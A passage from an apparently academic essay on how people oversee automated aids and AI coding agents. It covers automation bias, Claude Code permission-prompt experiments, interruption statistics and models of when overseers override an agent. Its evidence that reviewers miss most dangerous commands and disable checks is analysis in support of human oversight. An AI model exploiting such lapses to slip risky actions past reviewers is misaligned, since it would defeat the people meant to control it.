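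Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, looked more closely at what people do before they accept wrong advice. In their first experiment, 56 engineering students supervised the simulated life-support system of a space capsule. For 42 of them, an aid diagnosed each fault. These students could check the diagnosis against the system's readings before accepting it, and the researchers told them to do so, warning that the aid could be wrong. The aid got 18 faults right and the next one wrong. Eighteen of the 42 accepted the wrong diagnosis, whereas only one of the 14 students without an aid misdiagnosed that fault.

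Eleven of those 18 had opened every reading they needed to see that the aid was wrong. The students who caught the error slowed down when the readings contradicted the aid, but these eleven spent no longer on each reading than usual. Manzey and colleagues call this "looking-but-not-seeing".

To test this explanation, they ran a second experiment with 88 students, stopping the simulation as soon as each student had responded to a wrong diagnosis and asking what the student had seen. Eleven students had accepted the diagnosis. Six of them had not checked everything, and four had opened all the necessary readings but could not correctly recall them. Three of these four reported a normal nitrogen flow when it had been much too low. Only one of the eleven was aware that the readings contradicted the diagnosis. Poor memory is an unlikely explanation, because only 4 of the 77 students who caught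 the error had similar trouble recalling what they had checked.

Most of the students who failed to override the aid, then, went wrong before they had any contrary evidence to weigh. The effort required also mattered, but less. In the first experiment, students checked 97.6% of the necessary readings when a diagnosis required two, 93.1% when it required three or four, and 91.1% when they also had to intervene in the system to be sure.

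### A dangerous command among routine prompts

Approving an AI agent's commands is similar to checking an aid's diagnoses, but the requests come far more often. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 professional testers, whom the company hired through a research vendor for a coding study. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which did not run even if the tester approved it.

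Only 143 testers (13.6%) blocked the command. Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. An automated classifier, which Anthropic was about to make the default replacement for manual approval, blocked 89% of the same commands, so the danger was not especially hard to recognise.

People do much better when they expect a threat. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026) reports 409,000 decisions from a browser game in which players approve or deny an agent's commands under time pressure. About 34% of the commands were threats, and players knew they were being tested. They missed a third of the threats overall, but only 11.7% of the obviously destructive ones.

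Players in the game blocked obviously destructive commands 88% of the time, which gives a rough value for r. If Anthropic's testers would have blocked the command at the same rate when they took it in, then q was 0.136/0.88, or about 15%. By the same calculation, q would have been about 19% early in a session and 6% after 50 prompts. The estimate is crude because the people and the commands were different, and because players who expect threats may also be more likely to reject a command they have read.

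Anthropic published the experiment to support a change to its own product, and that change looks better if people perform worse. The testers worked in a test environment, not on their own projects, so they would have lost nothing if a file had been destroyed. Real users have more reason to be careful. But the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, though not on what, which might have made them more careful than usual.

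The fall from 17% to 5% is hard to interpret because each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people. Unless the command appeared at a random point, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been the ones who click quickly.

Even if the decline is real, it does not by itself favour habit over accumulation. An accumulation model would also predict that someone who has seen 50 harmless commands will approve the next one more readily, because they have good evidence that the agent's commands are usually harmless.

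Users' responses to plans are more informative. Claude Code sometimes presents a plan for approval before it starts work. Users reject 39% of these plans but only 3% of requests to run individual commands. Both come from the same agent, so differences in how much users distrust it can hardly explain the gap. Anthropic interprets the gap as a sign that people examine plans but approve commands with little scrutiny.

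However, part of the difference must come from what people are judging. A plan usually contains something the user would like to change, and rejecting it may just be a request for a revision. Most individual commands are routine, and if 97% of them are fine, a perfect reviewer would approve 97%. The approval rate is therefore evidence of inattention only when combined with the experiment. After 50 prompts, testers blocked a clearly dangerous command about 5% of the time, hardly more often than users reject an ordinary one.

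Older research on computer security suggests why this happens. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) cites a 2010 finding by Böhme and Köpsell that people accept consent dialogs by rule of thumb when the dialogs look like familiar boilerplate. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) likewise reported that they became less careful over time, clicked through prompts they recognised and sometimes skipped the review when they were in a hurry.

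### The cost of looking

Clicking through prompts without reading them can be a reasonable way to save time. Suppose a programmer believes that one prompt in 1,000 contains a command whose damage would take two hours to repair. Two hours is 7,200 seconds, so reading every prompt saves at most 7.2 seconds per prompt on average. If it takes 10 seconds to read and understand a command, the programmer is better off not reading. If one prompt in 500 were dangerous, reading would save up to 14.4 seconds per prompt and be worth the effort. This calculation doesn't apply when the damage can't be repaired.

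It also suggests why Anthropic's testers might have missed so much. They had nothing of their own to lose, so reading saved them no repair time.

Prompts often take effort to evaluate because they show a command but not its effects. A request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. Uninformative prompts were a factor in 31 reports. In 80, the agent's actions had been approved automatically, a setting some users switch on to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. The analysis covers only reports of trouble, so it cannot show how often automatic approval does no harm.

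Many users have removed most of the permission prompts. According to Anthropic, by June 2026, 48% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let the agent run practically any command without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. Without a prompt, a user who distrusts an action has to interrupt the agent or change the settings, and both take more effort than clicking "no".

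Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that full automatic approval rises with experience, from about 20% to over 40% of sessions. Saving effort may also explain part of this rise. The study notes that some users may only be replacing the default setting with one they prefer. Anthropic took the gradual rise as a sign of accumulating trust, but it would also appear if each user changed the setting once, on a day when approving actions was particularly tedious, and never changed it back.

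Attention may also decline over longer periods. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, a position paper that draws on research into other kinds of automation, argues that extended use of AI systems weakens the abilities that overseers need. If so, experienced users would catch fewer errors even when they tried to watch closely.

### Why people interrupt agents

Interruptions should be a better measure of distrust than rejected prompts because nobody interrupts an agent by reflex, but many interruptions may still have little to do with distrust. In the Anthropic usage study, users with around 10 sessions interrupted Claude Code in about 5% of turns, and more experienced users did so in about 9%. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, stops to ask a question or is interrupted.

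Anthropic had its model Claude read a sample of 500,000 interruptions and group them by reason. The most common were:

| Reason for interrupting | Share of interruptions |
|---|---|
| To provide missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| The agent was slow, hanging or doing too much | 17% |
| The user had received enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| The user wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
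| The user's requirements had changed | 5% |

The last three reasons, which together account for 19% of interruptions, do not require any failure by the agent. The largest category includes both users' omissions and agents' errors. A programmer might interrupt because they forgot to mention which database to use, or because they see the agent editing the wrong file. An agent that hangs has failed in a sense, but a user can stop it without expecting it to fail again.

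Distrust may still play a part in some interruptions that seem to have other causes. Claude inferred the reasons from the record of each session, and people do not always type what they think. A user who no longer trusted the agent to release code to customers, and so did it by hand, could appear in the table as wanting to take the next step themselves. The listed reasons also cover only 68% of interruptions.

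Even so, fitting an accumulation model to all interruptions would be a serious mistake. Satisfied users who interrupted because they had received enough help would be counted as users whose distrust had reached the threshold. The fit would then produce a high drift or a low threshold from sessions that had gone well.

### Interruptions per turn and per action

The rise in interruptions from 5% to 9% of turns may reflect longer turns rather than a greater readiness to interrupt. Experienced users approve fewer actions one by one, so each of their turns may contain far more unreviewed work and give them more occasions to interrupt.

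Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) gives an idea of how large this effect could be. In sessions where the user seemed to be a novice at the task, each prompt led to about 5 actions by the agent. In expert sessions it led to about 12. Suppose that these numbers also applied to new and experienced users of Claude Code:

| | New users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
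| Turns interrupted | 5% | 9% |
| Actions per turn | 5 | 12 |
| Interruptions per 1,000 actions | 10 | 7.5 |

The rate per turn nearly doubles, while the rate per action falls by a quarter. If experienced users had been as likely as new users to interrupt at each action, they would have interrupted 11% to 12% of their turns. These numbers are only an illustration, because expertise at a task is different from experience with the tool, and a senior engineer may be using Claude Code for the first time.

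The rate per hour can fall in the same way. A user who interrupts 5% of 45-second turns does so once every 15 minutes of the agent's work, while a user who interrupts 9% of two-minute turns does so about once every 22 minutes. Anthropic found that the median turn stayed at around 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026.

Other published figures use different denominators. Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025. The agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled over the same months, so there may have been less to correct. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions when the classifier replaces manual approval. That figure seems to include the agent's own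 pauses for permission, so it does not mean that people override the agent nine times less often. The news site The Decoder wrote in its summary of the usage study that experienced users "don't intervene much more often", although their rate per turn was almost twice as high.

Testing a theory of distrust requires the number of overrides per error that the overseer has seen, which none of these rates measures. Errors per action also change, because agents improve and experienced users give them harder work. A user's interruptions could therefore rise per turn and fall per hour while staying the same per visible error.

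### Inattention as a lower drift

Supporters of accumulation models can accept nearly all of this. Overseers can only accumulate evidence they see, so one who looks away builds up distrust more slowly. In the example where distrust takes 20 minutes on average to reach the threshold, a programmer who watches half of the time would take 40 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of about 18 minutes. Gao and Lee's account of plant operators already includes attention that shifts between possible faults.

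A lower drift alone does not explain why people habitually approve prompts. In the earlier two-threshold example, the programmer starts at 1, rejects the command at 0 and approves it at 2. If they take in nothing about the command, the drift is zero and only noise moves them toward either threshold, so they would reject half of all commands. To reject only 5%, they would have to start at 1.9, with approval almost settled before the prompt appears. Habit would therefore enter the model as a starting point close to approval. Effort could enter as a higher threshold for stepping in, although it is difficult to tell a changed threshold from a changed drift.

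The model can then reproduce every result in this section, but only because attention, habit and effort each have their own parameter. If researchers infer a programmer's attention from the time of the override, no override time can disprove the model. They can explain a stop at the agent's seventh slip by normal drift, and a stop at the thirtieth by low drift because the programmer wasn't paying attention.

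To run a test that the accumulation model could fail, researchers would have to measure attention separately, for example by tracking eye movements or timing how long people spend on each reading. They could then compare overseers who watch the current error equally closely but have taken in different numbers of earlier errors. The model predicts more overrides among those who have taken in more. If the number made no difference, low drift could not explain the result away, because the researchers would already know what each person had seen.

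A variation on Anthropic's experiment could separate trust in an agent from the habit of clicking. After 50 harmless prompts, some testers would continue with the same agent but see prompts with a new layout. The agent's record would be unchanged, so the blocking rate should stay near 5% if it depends on trust, but rise if it depends on a habit tied to the look of the prompt. Anthropic reports no such comparison.

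Some existing evidence is hard to explain with a single accumulated quantity. In the second life-support experiment, some students saw a wrong diagnosis at the start and then 20 correct ones. Their trust ratings dropped sharply and took most of those 20 diagnoses to return to their initial level, but their checking never declined. They opened 97.4% of the necessary readings over the whole session, compared with 92.0% among students who had seen no failure. When the aid failed at the end, students who had seen an earlier failure accepted the wrong diagnosis in 2 of 44 cases, and the others in 9 of 44. These totals include students who had seen only five correct diagnoses.

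The number of correct diagnoses before the final failure made no significant difference. Among students with no earlier failure, 6 of 22 accepted the wrong diagnosis after five correct ones, and 3 of 22 did so after 20. If each success had built trust and made people less watchful, more students should have accepted the wrong diagnosis after 20, but the groups are too small to rule out such an effect.

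A model like Kamaraj and Lee's, in which good performance never reduces distrust, could explain why one failure had such a lasting effect on checking, but not why the trust ratings recovered. If accumulated distrust instead leaks away over time, the model could explain the recovery but not the lasting effect on checking. On the attention-and-habit view, the early failure gave the students a routine of thorough checking, which they kept after they came to trust the aid again.

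## Tests that separate accumulated distrust from single errors

Much of the evidence so far fits both accumulated distrust and a momentary trigger. Gao and Lee's model fit the plant data almost as well when the memory in trust was removed. Drivers in Zhong and colleagues' simulator took over in situations where both views predict a takeover. The people who turned away from a forecasting model chose only once, after many errors. Researchers need to test situations in which the two views make different predictions.

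### What each view predicts

Suppose an agent makes three errors, which add 2, 3 and 6 points of distrust. If distrust is a sum with no upper limit, and the overseer steps in when it reaches 10, the overseer steps in at the third error whatever order the errors come in, because no two of them add up to 10.

If half of the distrust fades between one error and the next, the order of the errors can determine whether the overseer steps in. With a threshold of 7, errors of 2, 3 and 6 points bring the total to 2, 4 and then 8, so the overseer steps in after the third error. In reverse order, the same errors bring the total to 6, 6 and 5, so the overseer never steps in. With a momentary trigger set at 5 points, the overseer steps in at the 6-point error in either order.

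The table extends this to other features of a session. Its last row covers the hazard, which is the chance that a person who has not yet overridden the agent will do so at the next error.

| What varies | Unlimited sum | Sum with a leak | Momentary trigger | Attention and habit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order of errors | No effect on the final total | More overrides if the worst errors come last | Override at the first intolerable error | More overrides if the worst errors come while people are still watching closely |
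| Spacing of errors | No effect | More overrides if errors are close together | No effect | Depends on when people look |
| One large error or several small ones with the same total | Same effect | Large error has more effect than small ones spread out | Only the large error matters | Large error is easier to notice |
| Long quiet period | No effect | Override less likely at the next error | No effect | Override less likely, because attention has lapsed |
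| Hazard over a run of equal errors | Rises | Rises, then levels off | Stays the same | Stays the same, or falls as attention lapses |

The second column assumes that only errors change the total. If correct actions lower it, as in the 20-minute example, a period of work without errors would also make an override less likely. Researchers could distinguish this from a leak by pausing the agent. A leak would lower the total even during the pause, but correct actions could not, because an idle agent performs none.

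A leak in accumulated distrust and a lapse of attention predict the same result after a period without errors. To tell them apart, researchers have to find out whether the person noticed the next error.

### Overrides that add up without memory

The number of people who have overridden an agent can only rise as errors continue, so a rising total doesn't show that distrust is accumulating. Suppose 100 people supervise identical agents, and each has a 10% chance of overriding at any error, regardless of earlier ones. Ten people override at the first error and nine of the remaining 90 at the second, for a total of 19. After ten errors, the total is about 65. On a graph, this looks like distrust building up, even though earlier errors didn't affect anyone's decision. A programmer who followed this rule would have about a 5% chance of stopping the agent at exactly the seventh error.

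The hazard is more informative. It is the share of people still supervising at the start of each period who step in before it ends. The table shows the hazard for the earlier examples, in which a programmer took 20 minutes on average to override the agent, either because distrust accumulated or because one mistake in 20 was intolerable.

| Period | Accumulated distrust | Momentary trigger |
|---|---|---|
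| Minutes 0 to 10 | 8% | 39% |
| Minutes 10 to 20 | 55% | 39% |
| Minutes 20 to 30 | 70% | 39% |
| Minutes 30 to 40 | 73% | 39% |

Differences between people complicate this test. Suppose nobody remembers earlier errors, but half of the overseers have a 30% chance of stepping in at each error and the other half have a 10% chance. The hazard is 20% at the first error, about 19% at the second and 18% at the third, because the less tolerant people tend to step in sooner and leave the group still being measured. The same sorting can hide accumulation, because it lowers the group's hazard even while each person's hazard rises. A flat hazard is therefore weak support for a momentary trigger. A rising hazard is much harder to explain without memory, provided that the errors do not get worse.

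### Strategies that look like accumulation

Psychologists have had a similar debate about decisions that take a second or two. In a typical task, people watch a cloud of flickering dots and judge whether it is moving left or right. Many researchers assumed that people add up the motion they see. Stine, Zylberberg and colleagues (2020) compared this assumption with two alternatives in *Differentiating between integration and non-integration strategies in perceptual decision making*. In extrema detection, a person ignores all the motion until one moment of it is strong enough to decide on. This is a momentary trigger with two limits, one for left and one for right. In the snapshot strategy, the person judges from a single glance at a random time.

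Stine and colleagues simulated all three strategies and found that the usual signs of accumulation could appear without it. One sign is that a brief pulse of motion affects choices equally whenever it occurs. Snapshots produce the same pattern because a person who looks at one random moment in each trial samples every moment about equally often over thousands of trials.

Greater accuracy with longer viewing is another sign of accumulation, but the two rival strategies can also produce it without combining observations. In both, a person who has seen nothing decisive by the time the display ends has to guess, and longer displays lead to fewer guesses.

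People also take longer to decide when the motion is weak. Extrema detection predicts this too, since weak motion rarely produces a moment of evidence strong enough to trigger a decision. The snapshot model does not predict it, because the time at which a person samples the evidence does not depend on the strength of the motion.

Rival models can match accumulation's accuracy because nobody can measure how clearly a person sees each moment of motion. One clear glimpse can be as useful as the average of many blurred ones. When Stine and colleagues later fitted accumulation and extrema detection to data from real people, extrema detection needed a signal four to seven times as strong.

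The researchers generated data with either an accumulation model or an extrema detection model, then tried to recover which one they had used. With 120 decisions, the comparison gave no strong support to either model in 181 of 200 cases. With 1,200 decisions, it was still inconclusive in 63 of 200. With 12,000, it identified the right model in nearly every case. Few overseers will override an agent even 120 times under comparable conditions.

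Stine and colleagues then designed a task that constrained the models more tightly. Six people each made about 1,800 decisions answering when they were ready, and about 3,000 in which the experimenters controlled how long the dots stayed on the screen. The dots were the same in both parts, so each model had to use the same value for clarity of vision in both. A separate test estimated non-decision time by having people answer as fast as they could when the motion was unmistakable.

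Extrema detection failed at least one of the tests for every person. Accumulation without a leak described three of the six people well. A leaky version fit two others, with evidence fading at a time constant of about 0.8 seconds, so a little over a third of it remained after that time. None of the models explained the sixth person's decisions well.

### Total evidence against the largest sample

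In *Temporal integration is a robust feature of perceptual decisions*, Hyafil, de la Rocha and colleagues (2023) replied with tests that need only one kind of task. They used experiments in which the evidence came in separate samples of known strength. Two monkeys judged sequences of seven pulses of motion, nine people judged the tilt of five to ten striped patterns, and five rats judged which of two speakers was louder. The monkeys alone completed more than 100,000 trials.

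One test used trials in which the largest sample favoured one answer and the total favoured the other. For example, four samples might favour "left" by 1, 2, 2 and 1 points, and then a fifth might favour "right" by 4. The total favours "left" by 2, but someone waiting for a striking sample would answer "right". Such conflicts made up 2.6% of trials for one monkey and 5.5% for the other, about 1,850 trials each. In all three species, choices followed the total more often than the largest sample.

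Another test compared early evidence with late evidence. Suppose the early samples strongly favour "right" and the late ones are neutral. Someone who adds up all the samples will nearly always answer "right". Someone who uses only the early half or only the late half, with equal probability, will answer "right" about 75% of the time, because they have to guess when they use the late half. The monkeys' choices were closer to adding up both halves, although the pattern was less clear for one of them.

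A simpler argument rests on accuracy. Eight of the nine people were more accurate than anyone could be using one sample per trial, and six were more accurate than the best possible version of extrema detection. Hyafil and colleagues also expected extrema detection to give large samples a disproportionate influence on the monkeys' choices, but this test failed because simulations of the fitted extrema detection model showed the same gradual pattern as accumulation.

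Together, these experiments strongly support the claim that people can add up evidence over a few seconds. We can infer less from them about overseers, partly because the tasks required an overall judgement and rewarded participants for making it well. A programmer isn't told to judge whether an agent's work over an afternoon was good or bad overall, and one who would stop the agent only for a serious error may have no reason to keep a running total.

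A test could have an overseer watch one agent make six errors worth 2 points each and another make a single error worth 5. The first agent has the higher total, at 12 points, but the second has the worse single error. Accumulation with little leak predicts more overrides of the first agent, while a momentary trigger predicts more of the second.

### Comparisons in traffic

Road users provide a more practical test because they decide for themselves when to act. Of the 28 traffic publications that Bontje and colleagues reviewed, seven compared accumulation models with models in which a person acts when what they perceive at that moment crosses a fixed threshold. Five favoured accumulation, one found a partial advantage for it, and one favoured the fixed threshold.

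One of the five, *Using perceptual cues for brake response to a lead vehicle* (Xue, Markkula and Yan, 2018), was a simulator experiment on braking. Each driver went through nine scenarios in which the vehicle ahead slowed down, with different speeds, distances and rates of braking. The researchers compared a model in which drivers brake as soon as looming passes a fixed level with models in which looming and other cues add up over time. The fixed-level model could not reproduce the spread of braking times, and the accumulation models fitted them better. But a statistical regression that did not represent the driver's mental process fitted the data better still.

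Steering allows an even more direct comparison. Suppose a car drifts off its line, and the error grows by 0.5 units a second in a slow case and 2 units a second in a fast one. A driver who reacts to a fixed error of 1 unit will correct the steering after 2 seconds in the slow case and 0.5 seconds in the fast one. A driver who instead adds up the error over time until the total reaches 1 will correct after 2 seconds in the slow case, at an error of 1 unit, and after 1 second in the fast case, at an error of 2 units.

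In *Steering is initiated based on error accumulation* (Goodridge, Mole and Billington, 2022), 20 drivers steered towards a line that appeared intermittently at different positions and angles. An accumulation model fitted their corrections better than a fixed-threshold model. However, even with a fixed threshold, a delay in moving the hands would let a fast-growing error get larger before the driver steered, so a fair comparison has to allow for that delay. Bontje and colleagues report that a study of steering towards curves by Goodridge and colleagues (2023) included a fixed delay, and its results again favoured accumulation.

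Two of the five favourable results come from a single dataset, and the other three share an author with the review itself, so the five are not independent confirmations. Only three of the five came from fitting both kinds of model to the same data, while the other two came from comparing predictions with behaviour by inspection. The one unfavourable comparison is not quite fair either, since it concerned pedestrians crossing in front of a vehicle that might yield and used an accumulation model with parameters from earlier data.

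Accumulation models also don't consistently outperform other models. In one publication, an accumulation model reproduced the shape of drivers' speed adjustments better than established car-following models, but had larger errors at individual moments. In another, an accumulation model predicted pedestrians' decisions about as well as a neural network. Only ten of the 28 publications tested an accumulation model on observations, conditions or datasets that were not used to fit it.

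The review also describes a 2021 study of real crashes and near-crashes, in which a braking model fitted better when looming continued to add up, at a reduced rate, while the driver looked away from the road. This supports the idea that inattention slows accumulation without stopping it. The review does not cover takeovers from automation.

### Trust after each success and failure

Researchers can test whether distrust carries over between errors by asking people about their trust after every outcome. Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021), in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, used this method with 75 people in a memory test. Participants looked at 150 pictures and then picked the familiar one from each of 40 pairs. For each pair, they chose once unaided, received a recommendation from an automated aid, made a final choice and learned whether it was right. Then they rated their trust in the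 aid from 0 to 100. The aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the group.

| Person's first choice | Aid's recommendation | Final choice | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

An error by the aid reduced trust more when the person had known the right answer but switched to the aid's wrong answer than when they had kept their own answer. How much distrust an error adds therefore depends on its consequences as well as on the error itself.

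Yang and colleagues conclude that failures affect trust more than successes do, but the average changes in trust alone don't establish this. Suppose someone with no memory rates trust at 80 after every success and 75 after every failure. If the aid is right 80% of the time in random order, most failures follow a success and lower the rating by 5 points, while most successes follow another success and change nothing. The average change is −4 after a failure and +1 after a success, close to what the experiment found.

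The final ratings rule out this explanation. Trust after the last trial averaged 56.6 in the group with the least reliable aid and 81.6 in the group with the most reliable one, although the groups had started with a similar general willingness to trust automation. If people had reacted only to the latest recommendation, their trust would have switched between two levels, and the changes in the table imply that these levels would be at most about 7 points apart. Because the gap was 25 points, their ratings must have reflected many earlier trials.

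However, trust can depend on the past without being a growing sum. Yang and colleagues describe a model by Guo and Yang in which trust follows a Beta distribution, a standard way to represent a belief about a rate of success. In a simple version, trust is S/(S + F), where S grows with each success and F with each failure. Suppose a success adds 1 to S and a failure adds 3 to F. A failure then lowers trust from 80% to 62% if S is 8 and F is 2, but only from 80% to 78% if S is 120 and F is 30.

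In this model, trust stabilises as experience grows, whereas an unlimited sum of distrust keeps rising. Researchers could separate the two by keeping the errors the same and varying the amount of correct work between them. More correct work would raise the model's running estimate but leave a sum of errors unchanged.

The experiment measured trust, not overrides. Participants could reject each recommendation, but Yang and colleagues do not report whether participants rejected more of them as failures accumulated.

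### A robot that failed twice

A robot experiment comes closer to measuring the hazard. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics and Trust Repair* (Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues, 2025), 30 students at Virginia Tech worked with a four-legged robot on two tasks inspired by construction sites. The robot fetched foam bricks for a small wall in one task and counted the bricks left in storage in the other. In each task it first succeeded and later failed, then displayed a sad face, apologised and asked for a second chance.

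After each task, the researchers asked participants whether they would give the robot another chance at a similar task. After one failure 90% said yes, and after two failures 63% did. If each failure had independently led 10% of those still willing to refuse, 81% would have said yes after the second. The larger drop suggests that the first failure still affected participants' judgment when the second one happened.

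The exact hazard depends on who answered the second time. Naderi and colleagues write that the sequence was repeated if participants agreed to continue, which would leave 27 people, but they also report average trust ratings from all 30 at every stage. The 63% figure could be either 17 out of 27 or 19 out of 30.

| Who answered the second question | Refused after one failure | Refused after two, among those willing after one |
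|---|---|---|
| Only the 27 who had said yes | 3 of 30 (10%) | 10 of 27 (37%) |
| All 30, and the three refusers refused again | 3 of 30 (10%) | 8 of 27 (30%) |
| All 30, and the three refusers changed their minds | 3 of 30 (10%) | 11 of 27 (41%) |

The hazard at least triples in every case, but with so few people this is not conclusive. If the true chance of refusing were the same both times, an increase at least as large as in the middle row would occur about 6% of the time, and one at least as large as in the top row about 2%. Differences in tolerance between people cannot explain the rise, because they would make the hazard fall.

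Some participants explained their refusal by pointing to "two errors in two simple tasks". This explanation relies on memory of earlier errors. People's explanations of their own choices can be unreliable, but this one is consistent with the quantitative results.

The change of task is a more serious problem. Because the second failure was at a new task, a participant might have concluded that the robot was bad at everything, rather than adding up two equal errors. The tasks also differed in appeal. When asked which task they would rather give the robot in future, 77% of participants chose delivery and 23% chose counting. Naderi and colleagues say they randomised the order of the tasks, yet they present the results as if delivery always came first. If it did, some people may have refused the second time because they had less use for a robot that counts bricks.

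The trust ratings do not show the same escalation. Trust fell by 19.5 points at the first failure and 20.1 at the second, and the apologies restored 44% and 38% of the loss, respectively. Following a short pause for reflection, trust averaged 65.2 after the first task and 61.0 after the second. That 4-point difference seems small beside the 27-percentage-point drop in willingness. A trust threshold could explain the mismatch if many people were just above it after the first task, but so could a simple rule of allowing one mistake.

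Saying yes also had little consequence for the participants, because they had no further job to give the robot after the second task. Someone might say yes out of politeness to a robot that had apologized, but still choose to carry the bricks themselves if there were another job. The question was also about using the robot again, which is closer to giving up a system than to stopping it partway through an action. The result is a promising hint that distrust accumulates, but the idea still needs a test in which people actually override a system.

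### A decisive experiment with an AI agent

In such a test, researchers could plant errors in the code edits that an AI agent makes for programmers. Participants would earn a bonus for a finished program, which they could lose by missing an error. If they stopped the agent, they would have to complete the work by hand, so an unnecessary override would waste their time.

The researchers would first set the step sizes by testing people who have never used the agent. Suppose 10% of them stop the agent when it misnames a file, and 40% stop it when it deletes a folder they can restore. If people's thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 20 points, the misnamed file adds 2 points of distrust and the deleted folder adds 8. The same numbers can set the limits for a momentary trigger, because the two models make the same prediction about a first error.

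In the main experiment, each participant would watch the agent for 40 minutes without being able to stop it, and would mark every action as right or wrong. These marks would show whether they had noticed the errors. A stop button would then become active, and the agent would make one final error worth 2 points. If the button were active from the start, less tolerant participants would stop the agent early, and the groups that had seen more errors would contain only the more patient participants by the time of the final error.

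The earlier errors would add up to 8 points in every group except a comparison group that sees no errors. The table gives the predicted share of participants who stop the agent by the time of the final error. "Late" means two minutes before the final error. The leaky total halves every ten minutes.

| Errors during the first 40 minutes | Unlimited sum | Leaky total | Momentary trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
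| None | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| One 8-point error at the start | 50% | 13% | 10% |
| One 8-point error late | 50% | 45% | 10% |
| Four 2-point errors, ten minutes apart | 50% | 19% | 10% |
| Four 2-point errors, all late | 50% | 45% | 10% |
| A 6-point error at the start and a 2-point error late | 50% | 21% | 10% |
| A 2-point error at the start and a 6-point error late | 50% | 37% | 10% |

The timing of button presses would provide a further test. Under the unlimited sum, 40% of participants in each group that had seen errors would already be past their threshold and would press as soon as the button worked. Under a momentary trigger, nobody would press until the final error.

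About 20 people per group would usually be enough to tell 50% from 10%, but telling 19% from 10% would take more than 200. If distrust leaks away quickly, researchers running a small experiment could easily mistake it for a momentary trigger. Before recruiting anyone, they should therefore simulate data from each model, as Stine and colleagues did, to check that the wrong one does not fit equally well. They should also publish the models and their parameters in advance, including the leak rate, which they could estimate from a separate group.

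Removing the stop button is artificial and may change how people watch, so another group of participants should have the button from the beginning and see a run of identical 2-point errors. The researchers would record the hazard at each error. If the hazard rose from one error to the next among people who had marked every error as wrong, that would be hard to reconcile with a momentary trigger.

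## Whether the override threshold stays fixed

Most accumulation models assume that a person overrides the agent at the same level of evidence however long they have been watching. But the threshold may change as people get impatient, deadlines approach, and stopping the agent saves less trouble the closer it is to finishing. If the threshold does change, researchers cannot tell from the time of an override how much distrust had built up.

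### Falling thresholds and urgency signals

In *Of monkeys and men*, Boehm, Hawkins and colleagues (2015) review two ways people could need less evidence as time passes. The threshold can fall, or it can stay fixed while a growing urgency signal multiplies the incoming evidence. Both speed up slow decisions, but the urgency signal also magnifies noise, which makes late decisions more variable.

The main argument for a falling threshold is that deliberation takes time. Suppose a programmer answering approval prompts needs 3 points of evidence for either answer, with σ = 1. A command they understand well, with a drift of 2 points per second, takes 1.5 seconds on average. A command they can't judge at all has a drift of zero, so it takes 9 seconds on average and the answer is no better than chance. The programmer doesn't know in advance which kind of command will appear, but the longer they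 are undecided, the less likely more thought is to help. Lowering the threshold after the first few seconds would save much of the time spent on commands they can't judge and hardly affect the clear cases.

This argument applies less well to someone watching an agent work, who can leave it running without settling for a guess. A better reason for their threshold to fall is that they may be running out of time to act. *Should I Stay or Should I Go?* models drivers deciding whether to turn left across oncoming traffic. As the oncoming car gets closer, the driver must decide quickly or lose the chance to go, so the model's threshold falls as the time until the car arrives gets shorter.

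An overseer's threshold might similarly fall as an agent nears an irreversible step, such as publishing a faulty program, and rise when the agent is about to finish a harmless job.

### Evidence from the laboratory and from traffic

Cisek, Puskas and El-Murr made an influential case for urgency in 2009. Participants watched coins move one at a time from a central pool to the left or the right and judged which side was collecting more. The researchers proposed that people multiply the current evidence by the time elapsed and decide when the result passes a fixed threshold. Coins that favoured one side early in a trial did not affect when people decided, but they would have if people had been adding up all the evidence.

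*On the neural implementation of the speed-accuracy trade-off* explains that the model smooths out noise by averaging over a short period, which makes it much like an accumulator with a fast leak and a falling threshold. The accumulation models that failed to fit the data "were not leaky enough".

Boehm and colleagues are cautious about why people behaved this way. Participants may have hurried because they knew the experiment would last until they had given a set number of correct answers, but the researchers did not vary the rewards to test this explanation. At least one other experiment did find that early evidence influenced decisions.

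Recordings from monkeys provide some support for urgency. *Bridging Neural and Computational Viewpoints on Perceptual Decision-Making* describes work by Hanks and colleagues, who recorded neurons in monkeys judging the direction of moving dots. Part of the neurons' activity rose over time regardless of the dots' motion, and it rose more steeply when the monkeys were under pressure to respond quickly.

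Hawkins, Forstmann and colleagues (2015), in *Revisiting the evidence for collapsing boundaries and urgency signals in perceptual decision-making*, compared fixed and falling thresholds on a much larger scale, using data from humans and monkeys in three kinds of task. The evidence favoured fixed thresholds overall, but falling thresholds did better when the decision makers had practised extensively or when rewards came after a delay. Because of the practice effect, people who have supervised agents for months may not have fixed thresholds, even if beginners do.

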